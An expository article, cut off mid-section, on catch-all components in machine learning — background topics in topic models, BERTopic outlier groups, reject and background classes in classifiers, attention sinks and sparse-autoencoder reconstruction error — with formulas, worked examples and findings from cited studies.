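# Catch-all components in machine learning models: what they absorb and what they can hide

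## What a catch-all component is and why models have them

A catch-all component is a part of a machine learning model, or of a tool for analysing one, that receives whatever the other parts do not account for. Some topic models, which sort the words of a document collection into subjects, keep a background list for words that belong to no subject. Some image classifiers have an extra output for pictures of things outside their known categories. In many large language models, much of the attention goes to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the text, even when that token carries almost no meaning. When researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers in simpler terms, the new version leaves out part of the original.

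Components with labels like "background" or "error" are worth examining closely because they are easy to skip over and could in principle contain computation that matters for safety.

### No room for "none of these"

Catch-all components exist because many systems have a rule that everything must go somewhere. Chemudugunta, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Modeling General and Specific Aspects of Documents with a Probabilistic Topic Model*, built a topic model in which every word of a document arrives by one of three routes: from a general topic, from a list of words special to that document, or from a background distribution that the whole collection shares. The probability of word $w$ in document $d$ is

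$$p(w\mid d)=\lambda_{\text{topic}}\sum_t p(w\mid t)\,p(t\mid d)+\lambda_{\text{special}}\,p'(w\mid d)+\lambda_{\text{background}}\,p''(w)$$

where the three $\lambda$s are the document's shares for the three routes and add up to one. There is no fourth route. If a word fits none of the topics well, the other two routes become more probable, and this happens even if the word is a poor fit there too.

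Classifiers have the same problem, because a predictive model returns an answer for any input, however unlike its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), starts from this fact. The remedy is to add $\varnothing$, meaning "no prediction", to the set of possible answers $\mathcal{Y}$, giving $\mathcal{Y}\cup\{\varnothing\}$. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) treats $\varnothing$ as one more label. That label must cover both inputs that fall between two known classes and inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

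### Softmax

In classifiers and in attention heads, the rule usually takes the form of softmax, a function that converts a list of scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Three scores of 0 and three scores of −100 both give weights of one third each, so the weights don't show whether the options are all equally good or all equally terrible. No weight can be exactly zero, because that would take an infinite gap between two scores, as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sink in Transformers*.

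Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, put the consequence for classifiers bluntly: softmax "by construction cannot return *none of the known classes*". They also describe an older repair by Matan and colleagues, which adds a constant to the denominator:

$$S_c=\frac{e^{l_c}}{e^{\alpha}+\sum_{c'}e^{l_{c'}}}$$

Here $l_c$ is the raw score of class $c$. The probabilities of the known classes can now sum to less than one. When every raw score is far below $\alpha$, nearly all of the probability goes to the constant, which Matan and colleagues interpret as "none of the above".

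### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It begins as the token's embedding, the vector that represents that token in the model's vocabulary. Every layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. If no change is useful at some position, a layer should therefore add zero there.

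Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. From the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i=W_Qx_i$, a key $k_i=W_Kx_i$ and a value $v_i=W_Vx_i$. It compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ in view (in a language model, $i$ itself and everything before it), turns the scores into weights with softmax, and averages the values:

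$$A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad r_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j,\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\,r_i$$

The $W$s are learned matrices, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The output then goes into the residual stream at $i$.

Since the weights sum to one, $r_i$ is a weighted average of value vectors, which is hard to make zero. It is near zero only if the values happen to cancel or if the positions that hold the weight have tiny value vectors.

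Suppose an attention head detects apostrophes, and the text so far contains none. If five irrelevant tokens each score 0, each gets a weight of 1/5, since $e^0=1$, and the head writes the plain average of their value vectors into the residual stream. Lowering all five scores by the same amount doesn't change the weights. If a sixth position scores 4, the denominator becomes $e^4+5$, or about 59.6. The sixth position then gets a weight of about 0.92, and each of the others gets about 0.017.

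If the sixth position also has a value vector close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about 8% of what it was. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives the general form: when the sink's value is zero, the output equals ordinary attention over the other tokens, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. A larger sink weight therefore means a smaller output. The sink does not block the head when a relevant token is present. If an apostrophe appears with a score of 8, it takes 98% of the weight and the sink's share drops below 2%.

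The sink's score has to grow with the length of the text to keep the same share of the weight. Against 1,000 irrelevant tokens, a score of 4 would capture only about 0.05 of the weight, and the sink would need a score of about 9.3 to get back to 0.92.

For at least one task, a softmax model needs a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a simplified task based on attention heads that other researchers had observed in real models. One of these heads, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the BOS token, the fixed marker at the beginning of the sequence. In the simplified task, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding BOS, when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must, with high probability, put almost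 all its attention weight on the BOS token at every non-trigger position.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a fair amount of attention weight stays on ordinary tokens at positions where the output should be zero. Then the value matrix must map those tokens to nearly zero. But the same matrix must also preserve their content for the output when the trigger appears, and it can't do both.

Ran-Milo also built a version with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. This version solves the task perfectly without a sink, so the sum-to-one constraint causes the sink. The theorem for deeper networks is weaker, guaranteeing only that a sink forms in at least one layer, at some position. A toy task also can't show how many of the sinks in a full-size model exist for this reason.

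### Sparse autoencoders

Neural networks seem to represent more properties than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions in the same space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull those directions apart. Its input is an activation $x$, for instance the residual stream vector at one token. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, an encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of hidden units, or latents, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

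$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The $b$s are constant offsets that training sets along with the matrices. Each latent has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space, and the latent's value in $z$ determines how much of that direction goes into the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing:

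$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises active latents, which keeps most of them at zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a stricter sparsity rule called TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token and makes the second term unnecessary. Another common variant, JumpReLU, sets each latent to zero when it falls below its own threshold.

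Under any of these rules the rebuilt vector differs somewhat from the original. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define the reconstruction error as the difference:

$$e=x-\hat{x}$$

The equation $x=\hat{x}+e$ holds exactly for every activation $x$, so $e$ must contain anything the active latents fail to express.

### Where the components come from

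Designers add some catch-all components on purpose, such as the background topic, the reject class and the sink logit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator of every attention head, which lets the head "pay no attention to any tokens". This bias is algebraically the same as the constant that Matan and colleagues put into classifiers. In the worked example, it would act as the sixth position, but it has no value vector.

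Register tokens are another deliberate addition. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) added a few extra tokens with no image content to transformers that process an image as a grid of patches, one token per patch. They discarded the extra tokens at the output. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) describes their purpose as providing separate capacity for computation that would otherwise take place in the patch tokens.

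Other catch-alls emerge in training without being designed. The best-known case is the first-token sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token takes this role for a structural reason, because every later position can attend to it while it can attend only to itself. SAEs also have dense latents, which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) define in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* as latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. These are unexpected because SAEs are built for sparse activity.

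Reconstruction error is what remains after subtracting an SAE's reconstruction from the model's activations. It has no weights of its own, so nobody can retrain or delete it directly. Training a different SAE changes the error even though the model stays the same.

### What fills the component

What a catch-all component absorbs depends on the loss, not on its name. In the topic model of Chemudugunta and colleagues, the background distribution has the same weak prior (0.01) as each ordinary topic, so nothing in the set-up marks it as the place for dull words. It differs from the topics because it has its own route for generating words, with the same prior share in every document, while the 200 topics share one route. Words that turn up everywhere, whether filler or political, go into the background because this makes the text more probable under the model, which is the topic-model equivalent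 of lowering the loss.

The loss of a TopK SAE also doesn't penalize latents for being active on many tokens, because it contains only the squared error. TopK limits each token to $k$ active latents but doesn't limit how many tokens a latent can be active on. A latent can therefore be active on half of all text, provided it reduces the error more than the latent it displaces.

Designers keep some control over a catch-all component because its structure limits what it can hold, though training determines what it does hold within those limits. A sink logit has no value vector, so it cannot pass content along and can only reduce a head's output. A register token goes through the layers like any other token and can carry a lot of information.

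### Four ways it goes wrong

*Over-absorption* happens when the catch-all absorbs structure that belongs in the other parts of the model. Chemudugunta and colleagues list the ten most likely background words for a collection of Associated Press news, and these include the stems "presid", "polici" and "govern". They call their background lists intuitive, and the lists do make sense as words common across an archive, but a reader who hoped to find the political vocabulary in the topics might disagree.

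*Leakage* is the opposite problem, where material that belongs in the catch-all ends up in other parts of the model. Dhamija and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with a background class, using letters as the background examples, and then tested it on Devanagari characters. Most fell into the background region, but the network classified many as digits with high probability.

A component can also be *idle*, meaning that it receives little or nothing. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of a sink logit that took little weight in several heads, where the first token remained the sink. Dead latents, which never activate on the test data, are also idle. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that dead latents made up from under 5% to over 95% of an SAE's latents, depending on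 the model studied.

In *repurposing*, the model uses the component for computation it wasn't assigned. Darcet and colleagues found that large vision transformers reuse the tokens of bland background patches to hold information about the whole image. These tokens lose much of the information about their own patches, so someone inspecting such a model could mistake the token for a patch of empty sky for a description of the sky.

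## Background topics in topic models

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), introduced by Blei, Ng and Jordan in 2003. It finds the subjects of a collection of documents without anyone listing them beforehand. In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. A football topic, for example, gives "goal" a high probability and "senate" a very low one. Each document has its own mixture of topics. To produce a word, LDA draws a topic from the document's mixture and then draws a word from that topic, ignoring word order. Training starts from the text and looks for topics and mixtures that could plausibly have produced it.

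A topic model assigns every word in a document to a topic, including function words such as "the". Function words appear in documents on every subject, so they tend to rank at the top of every topic's word list and displace the words that show what the topic is about. Most practitioners delete these stop words before training, which requires someone to compile a list of them. A background topic is meant to collect them during training instead.

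### A switch for each word

The three-route model of Chemudugunta and colleagues extends LDA with a hidden switch $x$ that picks the route for each word. It generates a collection like this:

1. Draw a word distribution for each topic, and one background distribution for the whole collection.
2. For each document, draw a mixture of topics, a distribution over special words, and the shares of the three routes.
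3. For each word, draw $x$ from the document's route shares. If $x=0$, draw a topic from the document's mixture and a word from that topic. If $x=1$, draw a word from the document's special distribution. If $x=2$, draw a word from the background.

Nobody observes the switches, so training has to infer them. It uses Gibbs sampling, which goes through the collection word by word, forgets where the current word came from, and draws a new origin for it given the assignments of all the other words. About 500 passes were often enough. For word $w$ in document $d$, the probability of the background is

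$$P(x=2)\;\propto\;\frac{N_{d2}+\gamma}{N_d+3\gamma}\times\frac{C_w+\beta_2}{\sum_{w'}C_{w'}+W\beta_2}$$

$N_d$ counts the words in the document, and $N_{d2}$ counts those now assigned to the background. $C_w$ counts how often word $w$ is assigned to the background across the collection, and $W$ is the size of the vocabulary. All counts leave out the word under consideration. The formula multiplies the background's share of the document by the word's share of the background. The priors $\gamma=0.3$ and $\beta_2=0.01$ have little influence. Half of the machine learning papers in one test collection were longer than 1,310 words, and 0.3 of a word makes no difference in papers that long. The topic route has the same form, with an extra factor for the topic's share of the document.

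Each assignment changes the counts used to make the next one, so a word that is often assigned to the background topic becomes more likely to be assigned there again.

*KERT* (Danilevsky, Wang and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler version to find key phrases in the titles of scientific papers. It has one background topic and no special words, and a weighted coin toss assigns each word either to the background or to the ordinary topics.

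### How a topic loses its own word

Suppose the background has a weight of 0.5 in some document and gives a certain word a probability of 0.01. A topic with a weight of 0.1 gives the same word a probability of 0.03. The rest of the document belongs to topics that hardly ever produce the word. Then the chance that the word goes to the background is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.01}{0.5\times0.01+0.1\times0.03}=\frac{0.005}{0.008}=62.5\%$$

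The word is three times as likely under the topic as under the background, but the model still assigns it to the background more often than not. With these weights, the word would have to be more than five times as likely under the topic for the model to assign it there more often.

The result depends heavily on the topic's weight in the document. If that weight were 0.4, the background would get only about 29% of the word's occurrences. The model therefore keeps a subject's vocabulary in the topic when a document is mostly about that subject, but assigns much of it to the background when the document only touches on the subject. Searches that use topic weights to find passing mentions are likely to miss some.

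*HiTR* (Azarbonyad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2018) uses the same fraction to clean up text before LDA is applied. It treats each document as a mixture of its own word distribution and that of the whole collection, with fixed weights. It computes how much of each word belongs to the document, rebuilds the document's distribution from that part, and repeats. Words that the collection explains well lose probability with each round until they fall below a threshold and drop out. The analyst controls how aggressive the cleaning is by setting the weights.

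### What the background collected

Chemudugunta and colleagues trained their model on four collections and reported how many words went to each catch-all route. The topics column below is calculated by subtraction.

| Collection | Special words | Background | Topics | Among the ten likeliest background words (stems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning papers (NIPS) | 25% | 10% | 65% | set, results, problem, function |
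| US patents | 58% | 5% | 37% | fig, invent, shown, claim |
| Associated Press news | 11% | 6% | 83% | nation, presid, polici, govern |
| Federal Register | 50% | 11% | 39% | tagnum, itag, requir, section |

None of the four lists contains "the" or "of", so the stop words were presumably removed before training. The background then absorbed the next most common words, some of which carry meaning. "Function" is a working term in machine learning, and by these figures about 2,500 of its occurrences went to the background, as did around 18,000 occurrences of "invent" in the patents. This is moderate over-absorption, because a word can be assigned to the background in some places and to a topic in others. The background lists alone don't show how many occurrences of "function" were assigned to topics. The Federal Register list also contains "tagnum" and "itag". These look like leftover document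 markup, which a catch-all should absorb.

The special words were a much larger catch-all than the background, accounting for more than half of the text in the patents. They also seem to provide most of the improvement over LDA in retrieval. For 500 queries made of rare words from the NIPS papers, the top-ranked document contained at least one query word 90.0% of the time with LDA, 99.2% with special words alone and 99.4% with special words plus a background. Adding the background made no significant difference in the tests of retrieval quality either.

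A topic model may also need more than one background distribution. In *Unveiling the semantic structure of text documents using paragraph-aware Topic Models*, Roca-Sotelo and Arenas-García (2018) labelled the paragraphs of 3,000 patents as general or specific and gave the general paragraphs their own set of topics. With one or two general topics, coherence (a score for how well a topic's top words belong together) was worse than with plain LDA, but with more general topics, the specific topics scored better than LDA's.

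The general topics from this experiment were still quite specific, though. One began with "optical, electrode, voltage, lens" and another with "sensor, vehicle, controller, switch". Plain LDA, run on the same patents, had kept optics as an ordinary topic. So the specific topics became cleaner partly because whole fields of technology moved into the general topics, which were meant for boilerplate. A coherence score for the specific topics can't detect that loss.

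### A stop-word topic that nobody designated

The opposite fault, leakage, is easy to see in LDA itself. In *Rethinking LDA* (2009), Wallach, Mimno and McCallum trained it on 1,016 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology without removing the stop words. Under the usual settings, one topic began "a field emission an electron the" and another "the a and to is of liquid". Azarbonyad and colleagues call topics like these "impure", and use "general" for topics that consist mostly of common words and appear in most documents.

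Wallach and colleagues traced the problem to the prior, the assumption about topic mixtures that LDA starts from. The probability that the next word in document $d$ belongs to topic $t$ is

$$\frac{N_{t|d}+\alpha m_t}{N_d+\alpha}$$

where $N_{t|d}$ counts the document's words already in topic $t$, and $\alpha m_t$ is a head start that the topic gets in every document. Most implementations use a symmetric prior, which gives all topics the same head start. But stop words make up a large part of every document. A single topic could hold them only if it were large everywhere, and a symmetric prior makes that improbable, so the stop words spread across many topics.

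An asymmetric prior lets each topic have its own prior weight, learned from the data. In one such model, a topic whose word list began "the a of to and is in" had a weight of 0.895, compared with 0.187 for a topic about carbon nanotubes and 0.061 for one about fullerenes. Nobody had added a background topic or marked any topic as special. Another topic, "sub is c or and n sup", seems to have collected the markup for subscripts and superscripts.

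Wallach and colleagues also tried an asymmetric prior over the words within topics, but it gave no benefit. They explain that this prior is a bad idea because it biases every topic toward the word frequencies of the whole collection, which builds the leakage of common words into the model.

With 50 topics, the asymmetric prior over topic mixtures raised the log probability per word (of the text together with its topic assignments) from −6.91 to −6.62 on the patent abstracts. On the two collections without stop words, New York Times articles and newsgroup posts, the increase was only 0.03. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the stop words their own topics, although the collections also differ in other ways. On patent abstracts held back from training, the improvement was smaller, at 0.05.

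The asymmetric prior also made the models less sensitive to the number of topics. When Wallach and colleagues increased the number from 25 to 100, 80% of the words in the largest original topic ended up in seven topics, compared with many more under the symmetric prior.

The catch-all topic collects words because they are frequent, so it can absorb meaningful words as well as function words. Wallach and colleagues point out that "model", "data" and "results" are so common in machine learning papers that practitioners often have to treat them as stop words, even though they carry meaning. They expect an asymmetric prior to handle such words better than a hand-made list. That may be right, but a topic with a large prior weight will attract words that occur in every paper, including meaningful ones.

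### Removing stop words after training

Stop words that end up in the topics might also distort how the model treats everything else. Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno (2017), in *Pulling Out the Stops*, tested this on New York Times articles and presidential State of the Union addresses, where a list of 524 stop words covered roughly 40–50% of the text. They compared keeping the stop words, deleting them before training, and deleting them from the model after training.

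Deleting stop words after training worked about as well as deleting them before, so the stop words had been hiding reasonable topics more than damaging them. With 50 topics on the New York Times articles, coherence was 0.060 with stop words, 0.127 when they were deleted before training and 0.121 when they were deleted afterwards. Schofield and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess a document's main topic from the topics' top words. Its accuracy was 47.1% with stop words, 69.4% with early deletion and 69.9% with late deletion.

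A topic about reviews lost terms that made it recognisable, and Schofield and colleagues remark that common content words seemed less well modelled when stop words were present. They also doubt that a catch-all topic can ever absorb stop words completely, because "the" is frequent enough to stay prominent in many topics.

Their results let us test that doubt, because they trained some models with the learned priors that Wallach and colleagues recommend and others without. Before any stop words were removed, the 50-topic models had a coherence of 0.060 with learned priors and 0.055 without. With 10 and 200 topics, the models without learned priors scored slightly higher. Learned priors may well gather many stop words in one place, but on this evidence they don't clean up the remaining word lists enough to show in the average coherence.

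*Assessing topic model relevance* concludes from tests on accident reports, health forum posts and machine learning abstracts that current practices do not adequately deal with stop words peculiar to a field. It proposes priors that demote such words from the start, and human raters preferred the resulting topics. Schofield and colleagues were less concerned about stop words, but the two papers partly measure different things. Schofield and colleagues mainly tested whether stop words change what the model learns about other words, and a model can pass that test while its topics remain tedious to read.

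### Outlier documents in BERTopic

Many recent studies use BERTopic, an open-source tool that sorts whole documents into topics instead of single words. A language model turns each document into a vector, a second step compresses the vectors to a few dimensions, and a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense groups. Each group becomes a topic, described by the words that set it apart from the others. Documents outside every group receive the label −1, much as a classifier with a reject option leaves some inputs unclassified.

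HDBSCAN first measures how crowded each document's surroundings are. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) gives the definition: a document's core distance is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, where $m$ is a setting. The algorithm then replaces the ordinary distance between two documents with what *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) writes as

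$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b)=\max\{d(a,b),\ \text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b)\}$$

HDBSCAN treats two documents that are 0.2 apart as 1.5 apart if the larger of their core distances is 1.5. This pushes isolated documents away from all the others. HDBSCAN then links the documents into a tree by these distances and keeps the branches that are big enough and stay intact over a wide range of densities.

A document can end up without a topic because it resembles nothing else or because it belongs to a tight group that is too small. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how QAnon radicalisation harms relationships, set the minimum cluster size at 50. With that setting, forty nearly identical sentences on a subject of their own would count as noise.

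The group labelled −1 is often the largest. In BERTopic's introductory example, on newsgroup posts, it holds 4,630 documents, while the largest real topic holds 693. The tool names the group after the words "can", "your", "will" and "any", which could have come from an LDA background topic. According to the documentation, users typically ignore the group.

The size of the outlier group varies enormously between studies. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Twitter Ego Networks* (2025) reports a high percentage of outliers among tweets and describes this as unsurprising for short, noisy texts. Kandala and Hoemann (2025), in *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data*, started with 59% outliers on diary-like entries in Belgian Dutch. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) found 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts in the outlier group on a social network populated only by AI agents. The QAnon study discarded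 128,667 sentences, or 35.3%. Egger (2026), in *TriTopic*, measured an average of 18.8% on four standard collections, from 8.6% for BBC stories to 27.8% for AG News. At the low end, *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) left 1.5% to 5.2% of about 271,000 Reddit documents in the outlier group.

That last spread came from a single corpus, where five of six requested topic counts gave the same clustering with 3,956 outliers and the sixth gave a different one with 14,015. Analysts also tune the number of outliers deliberately. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) chose its settings partly because they left few outliers. The size of the outlier group is therefore a poor measure of how much of a collection lacks a subject.

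### Putting the outliers back

Egger, who is presenting a rival method that assigns every document, calls discarding a third of the data unacceptable in fields such as legal discovery and medical records. BERTopic offers several ways to move outliers into the most similar topic, and analysts use them to varying degrees. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* moved every outlier to the nearest topic. In *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling*, Ozcan, Ozgozler and Sakar (2026) used rules to reassign outliers and merge topics, and their topics covered an average of 98.1% of documents across five sets of patents.

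Kandala and Hoemann reduced the number of outliers from 14,600 to 1,872, for a final coverage of 92%. Based on these counts, more than half of the entries that ended up with a topic initially had none, which the coverage figure alone does not show.

Seo, Jo and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt to reassign outliers, in a study of 2,246 Korean papers titled *How Does Science Education Research Respond to Sociopolitical Change?* They compared each outlier with the topics both by distinctive words and by overall meaning, and moved it only when both comparisons picked the same topic. Outliers fell from 763 to 373. Coherence rose from 0.410 to 0.460, and the topics' top words overlapped slightly less.

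Those scores are based only on each topic's top words, so they don't show whether a particular paper belongs in the topic it was assigned to. The counts are more informative. Of the 390 papers that moved, 190 went to the largest topic, a broad one about teacher professionalism and curriculum, which grew by about a third. The much narrower topic on STEAM education (science teaching combined with the arts) gained two. Some of those 190 papers surely belong in the broad topic, but leakage would produce the same pattern, with the vaguest remaining topic starting to fill the role of the removed catch-all.

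Ignoring outliers may mean missing early signs of new subjects. In *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models*, Zve, Icard and colleagues (2025) clustered news articles cumulatively, month by month, and tracked the outliers. On average, about 80% later joined a topic, in a French collection of 102 articles and an English one of 312. They interpret this as a sign that outliers can be the first articles on a new subject. The collections are small, and the rate ran from 41% to 100% depending on the language model. Adding articles also makes a collection denser, so some outliers would join a topic even if they had no connection to a new subject. Running the same articles in shuffled order would help separate the two effects.

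The French collection covered a dispute over a research centre that the energy company TotalEnergies planned to build on the campus of the École Polytechnique. Outliers that later joined a topic tended to use the vocabulary of the project's institutional supporters. Those that stayed outside more often contained words such as "greenpeace", "militant" and "recours" (a legal appeal), so an analyst who dropped the outlier group (−1) would have lost more of the opposition's side. The English collection, about greenhouse gas emissions, showed no significant difference in vocabulary.

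## Reject and background classes in classifiers

Unlike the clustering step in BERTopic, an ordinary classifier assigns every input to a class unless its designers add a way to reject some. They can either set a threshold on the classifier's confidence and reject inputs below it, or add an extra class and train it on examples of "everything else".

### Chow's rule

The threshold design goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when declining pays. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the usual set-up, in which a correct answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs $c$. If the classifier picks class $k$ for input $x$, its expected cost is the probability of being wrong, $1-p(k\mid x)$. The most probable class has the lowest expected cost, so the classifier should decline when even that cost exceeds $c$:

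$$\text{decline if}\quad \max_k p(k\mid x)<1-c$$

Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for a wrong diagnosis, and the classifier gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Choosing the most likely diagnosis has an expected penalty of 0.3, so declining is better. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once a class's probability is known to be above 0.8, the decision is the same whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

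The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes them as impossible to know exactly in practice. The rule also assumes that one of the known classes is correct, a problem that better probabilities wouldn't solve. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) distinguishes inputs that are ambiguous between known classes from inputs that belong to none of them. A smudged digit halfway between 1 and 7 gets two middling probabilities, so the threshold rejects it. But a letter that looks much more like a 7 than like any other digit can get a very high probability for 7 and pass the threshold.

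### An extra class for everything else

The extra-class design gives the network one more output and trains it on negatives, examples from outside the known classes. Dhamija and colleagues describe this as an extension of the constant that Matan and colleagues added to the softmax denominator. A network with an extra class computes a value for each input instead of using a constant.

Training a reject or background class on negative examples works if those examples represent whatever the classifier will meet later. They can't represent all of it, and the geometry of the last layer makes this problem worse.

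Take a network whose last hidden layer has two units, with activations $h=(h_1,h_2)$. It computes three scores:

$$s_{\text{cat}}=h_1,\qquad s_{\text{dog}}=h_2,\qquad s_{\text{other}}=-h_1-h_2$$

Cats in the training data lie around $(3,0)$, dogs around $(0,3)$ and the negatives around $(-2,-2)$. The network classifies all three groups well. A cat at $(3,0)$ gets scores of 3, 0 and −3, which softmax turns into a 95% probability of "cat".

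An unfamiliar animal at $(3,-3)$, where there was no training data, scores 3 for cat, −3 for dog and 0 for other, so the classifier also gives "cat" a probability of 95%. At $(6,-6)$, twice as far from the origin, that probability rises to 99.8%, so the classifier has become more confident farther from all the training data.

The general reason is simple. Along a ray $h=t\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction and $t$ is the distance from the origin, each class has the score

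$$s_k=t\,(w_k\cdot u)+b_k$$

with learned weights $w_k$ and offset $b_k$. The gaps between scores grow in proportion to $t$, so far enough out, the class with the largest slope $w_k\cdot u$ takes almost all of the probability. In this example, "other" has the largest slope over about 143 of the 360 degrees. Cats and dogs each get about 108.

More negative examples would move the boundaries, but one extra class cannot score highest in every direction. It outscores "cat" only on one side of a straight line, and on the other side a known class must score highest. The known classes therefore score highest in at least half of all directions. The same holds in a layer with a thousand units, where the boundary is a hyperplane instead of a line.

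This doesn't mean that half of all unfamiliar inputs get a known label, because the earlier layers determine which directions real inputs reach. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, extended the argument from the last layer to the whole network. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from constant offsets, within each one. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, where one class's score grows faster than the others. They proved that, under a mild condition, the probability of some class tends to 1 along almost every ray.

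The theorem doesn't guarantee that that class is the extra one. Hein and colleagues add that a reject option in the classifier won't catch these inputs either. However, the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have upper and lower limits. It also doesn't hold for all classifiers. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond to distance from stored examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from their data.

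### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed replacing softmax with OpenMax, which adds a distance measure to a trained classifier. For each class, OpenMax averages the score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances between those vectors and their average. The fitted curve $F_i(d_i)$ estimates the probability that an input at distance $d_i$ from the average is an outlier for class $i$.

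For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and moves part of each of the top $\alpha$ scores to an "unknown" class, numbered 0:

$$\omega_i=1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i),\qquad \hat v_i=\omega_i v_i,\qquad \hat v_0=\sum_i(1-\omega_i)\,v_i$$

Here $i$ is the class's rank and $v_i$ is its original score. (The printed algorithm has $1-F_i$ in place of $F_i$, which would penalise an image for being close to a class, but the accompanying text describes $F_i$.) The system then applies softmax to the adjusted scores and rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

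If $\alpha=10$, the leading class scores 10, and the image has an 80% chance of being an outlier for that class, then $\omega_1=1-0.9\times0.8=0.28$. The class's score falls to 2.8 and the other 7.2 points go to "unknown", making "unknown" about 80 times as probable as the class. Distance from the class mean grows in every direction, so OpenMax avoids the half-and-half limit of an extra linear class.

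Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. These were 50,000 from known ImageNet categories, 15,000 from other categories and 15,000 "fooling" images generated to get confident labels despite looking like nothing recognizable. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold. It was weak on classes similar to the known ones, such as another kind of shark, because their scores follow almost the same pattern as those of the known classes.

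### Training for low confidence

Dhamija and colleagues kept the negatives but dropped the extra class. Their Entropic Open-Set loss trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the $C$ known classes whenever it sees a negative:

$$J_E(x)=\begin{cases}-\log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c\\[2pt] -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a negative}\end{cases}$$

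$S_c(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $c$. With ten classes, the ideal output for a negative example is 0.1 for each class, and a threshold can then reject the example. Outlier Exposure has the same uniform target and an adjustable weight on the negatives (reviewed in Zhu, Ma et al., 2024, *Open-world Machine Learning*).

If the last layer has no offsets, an activation vector of zero gives every class a score of zero and therefore the same probability. The Objectosphere loss pushes negatives toward that point and known examples away from it:

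$$J_R(x)=J_E(x)+\lambda\begin{cases}\max(\xi-\lVert h(x)\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a known example}\\[2pt] \lVert h(x)\rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a negative}\end{cases}$$

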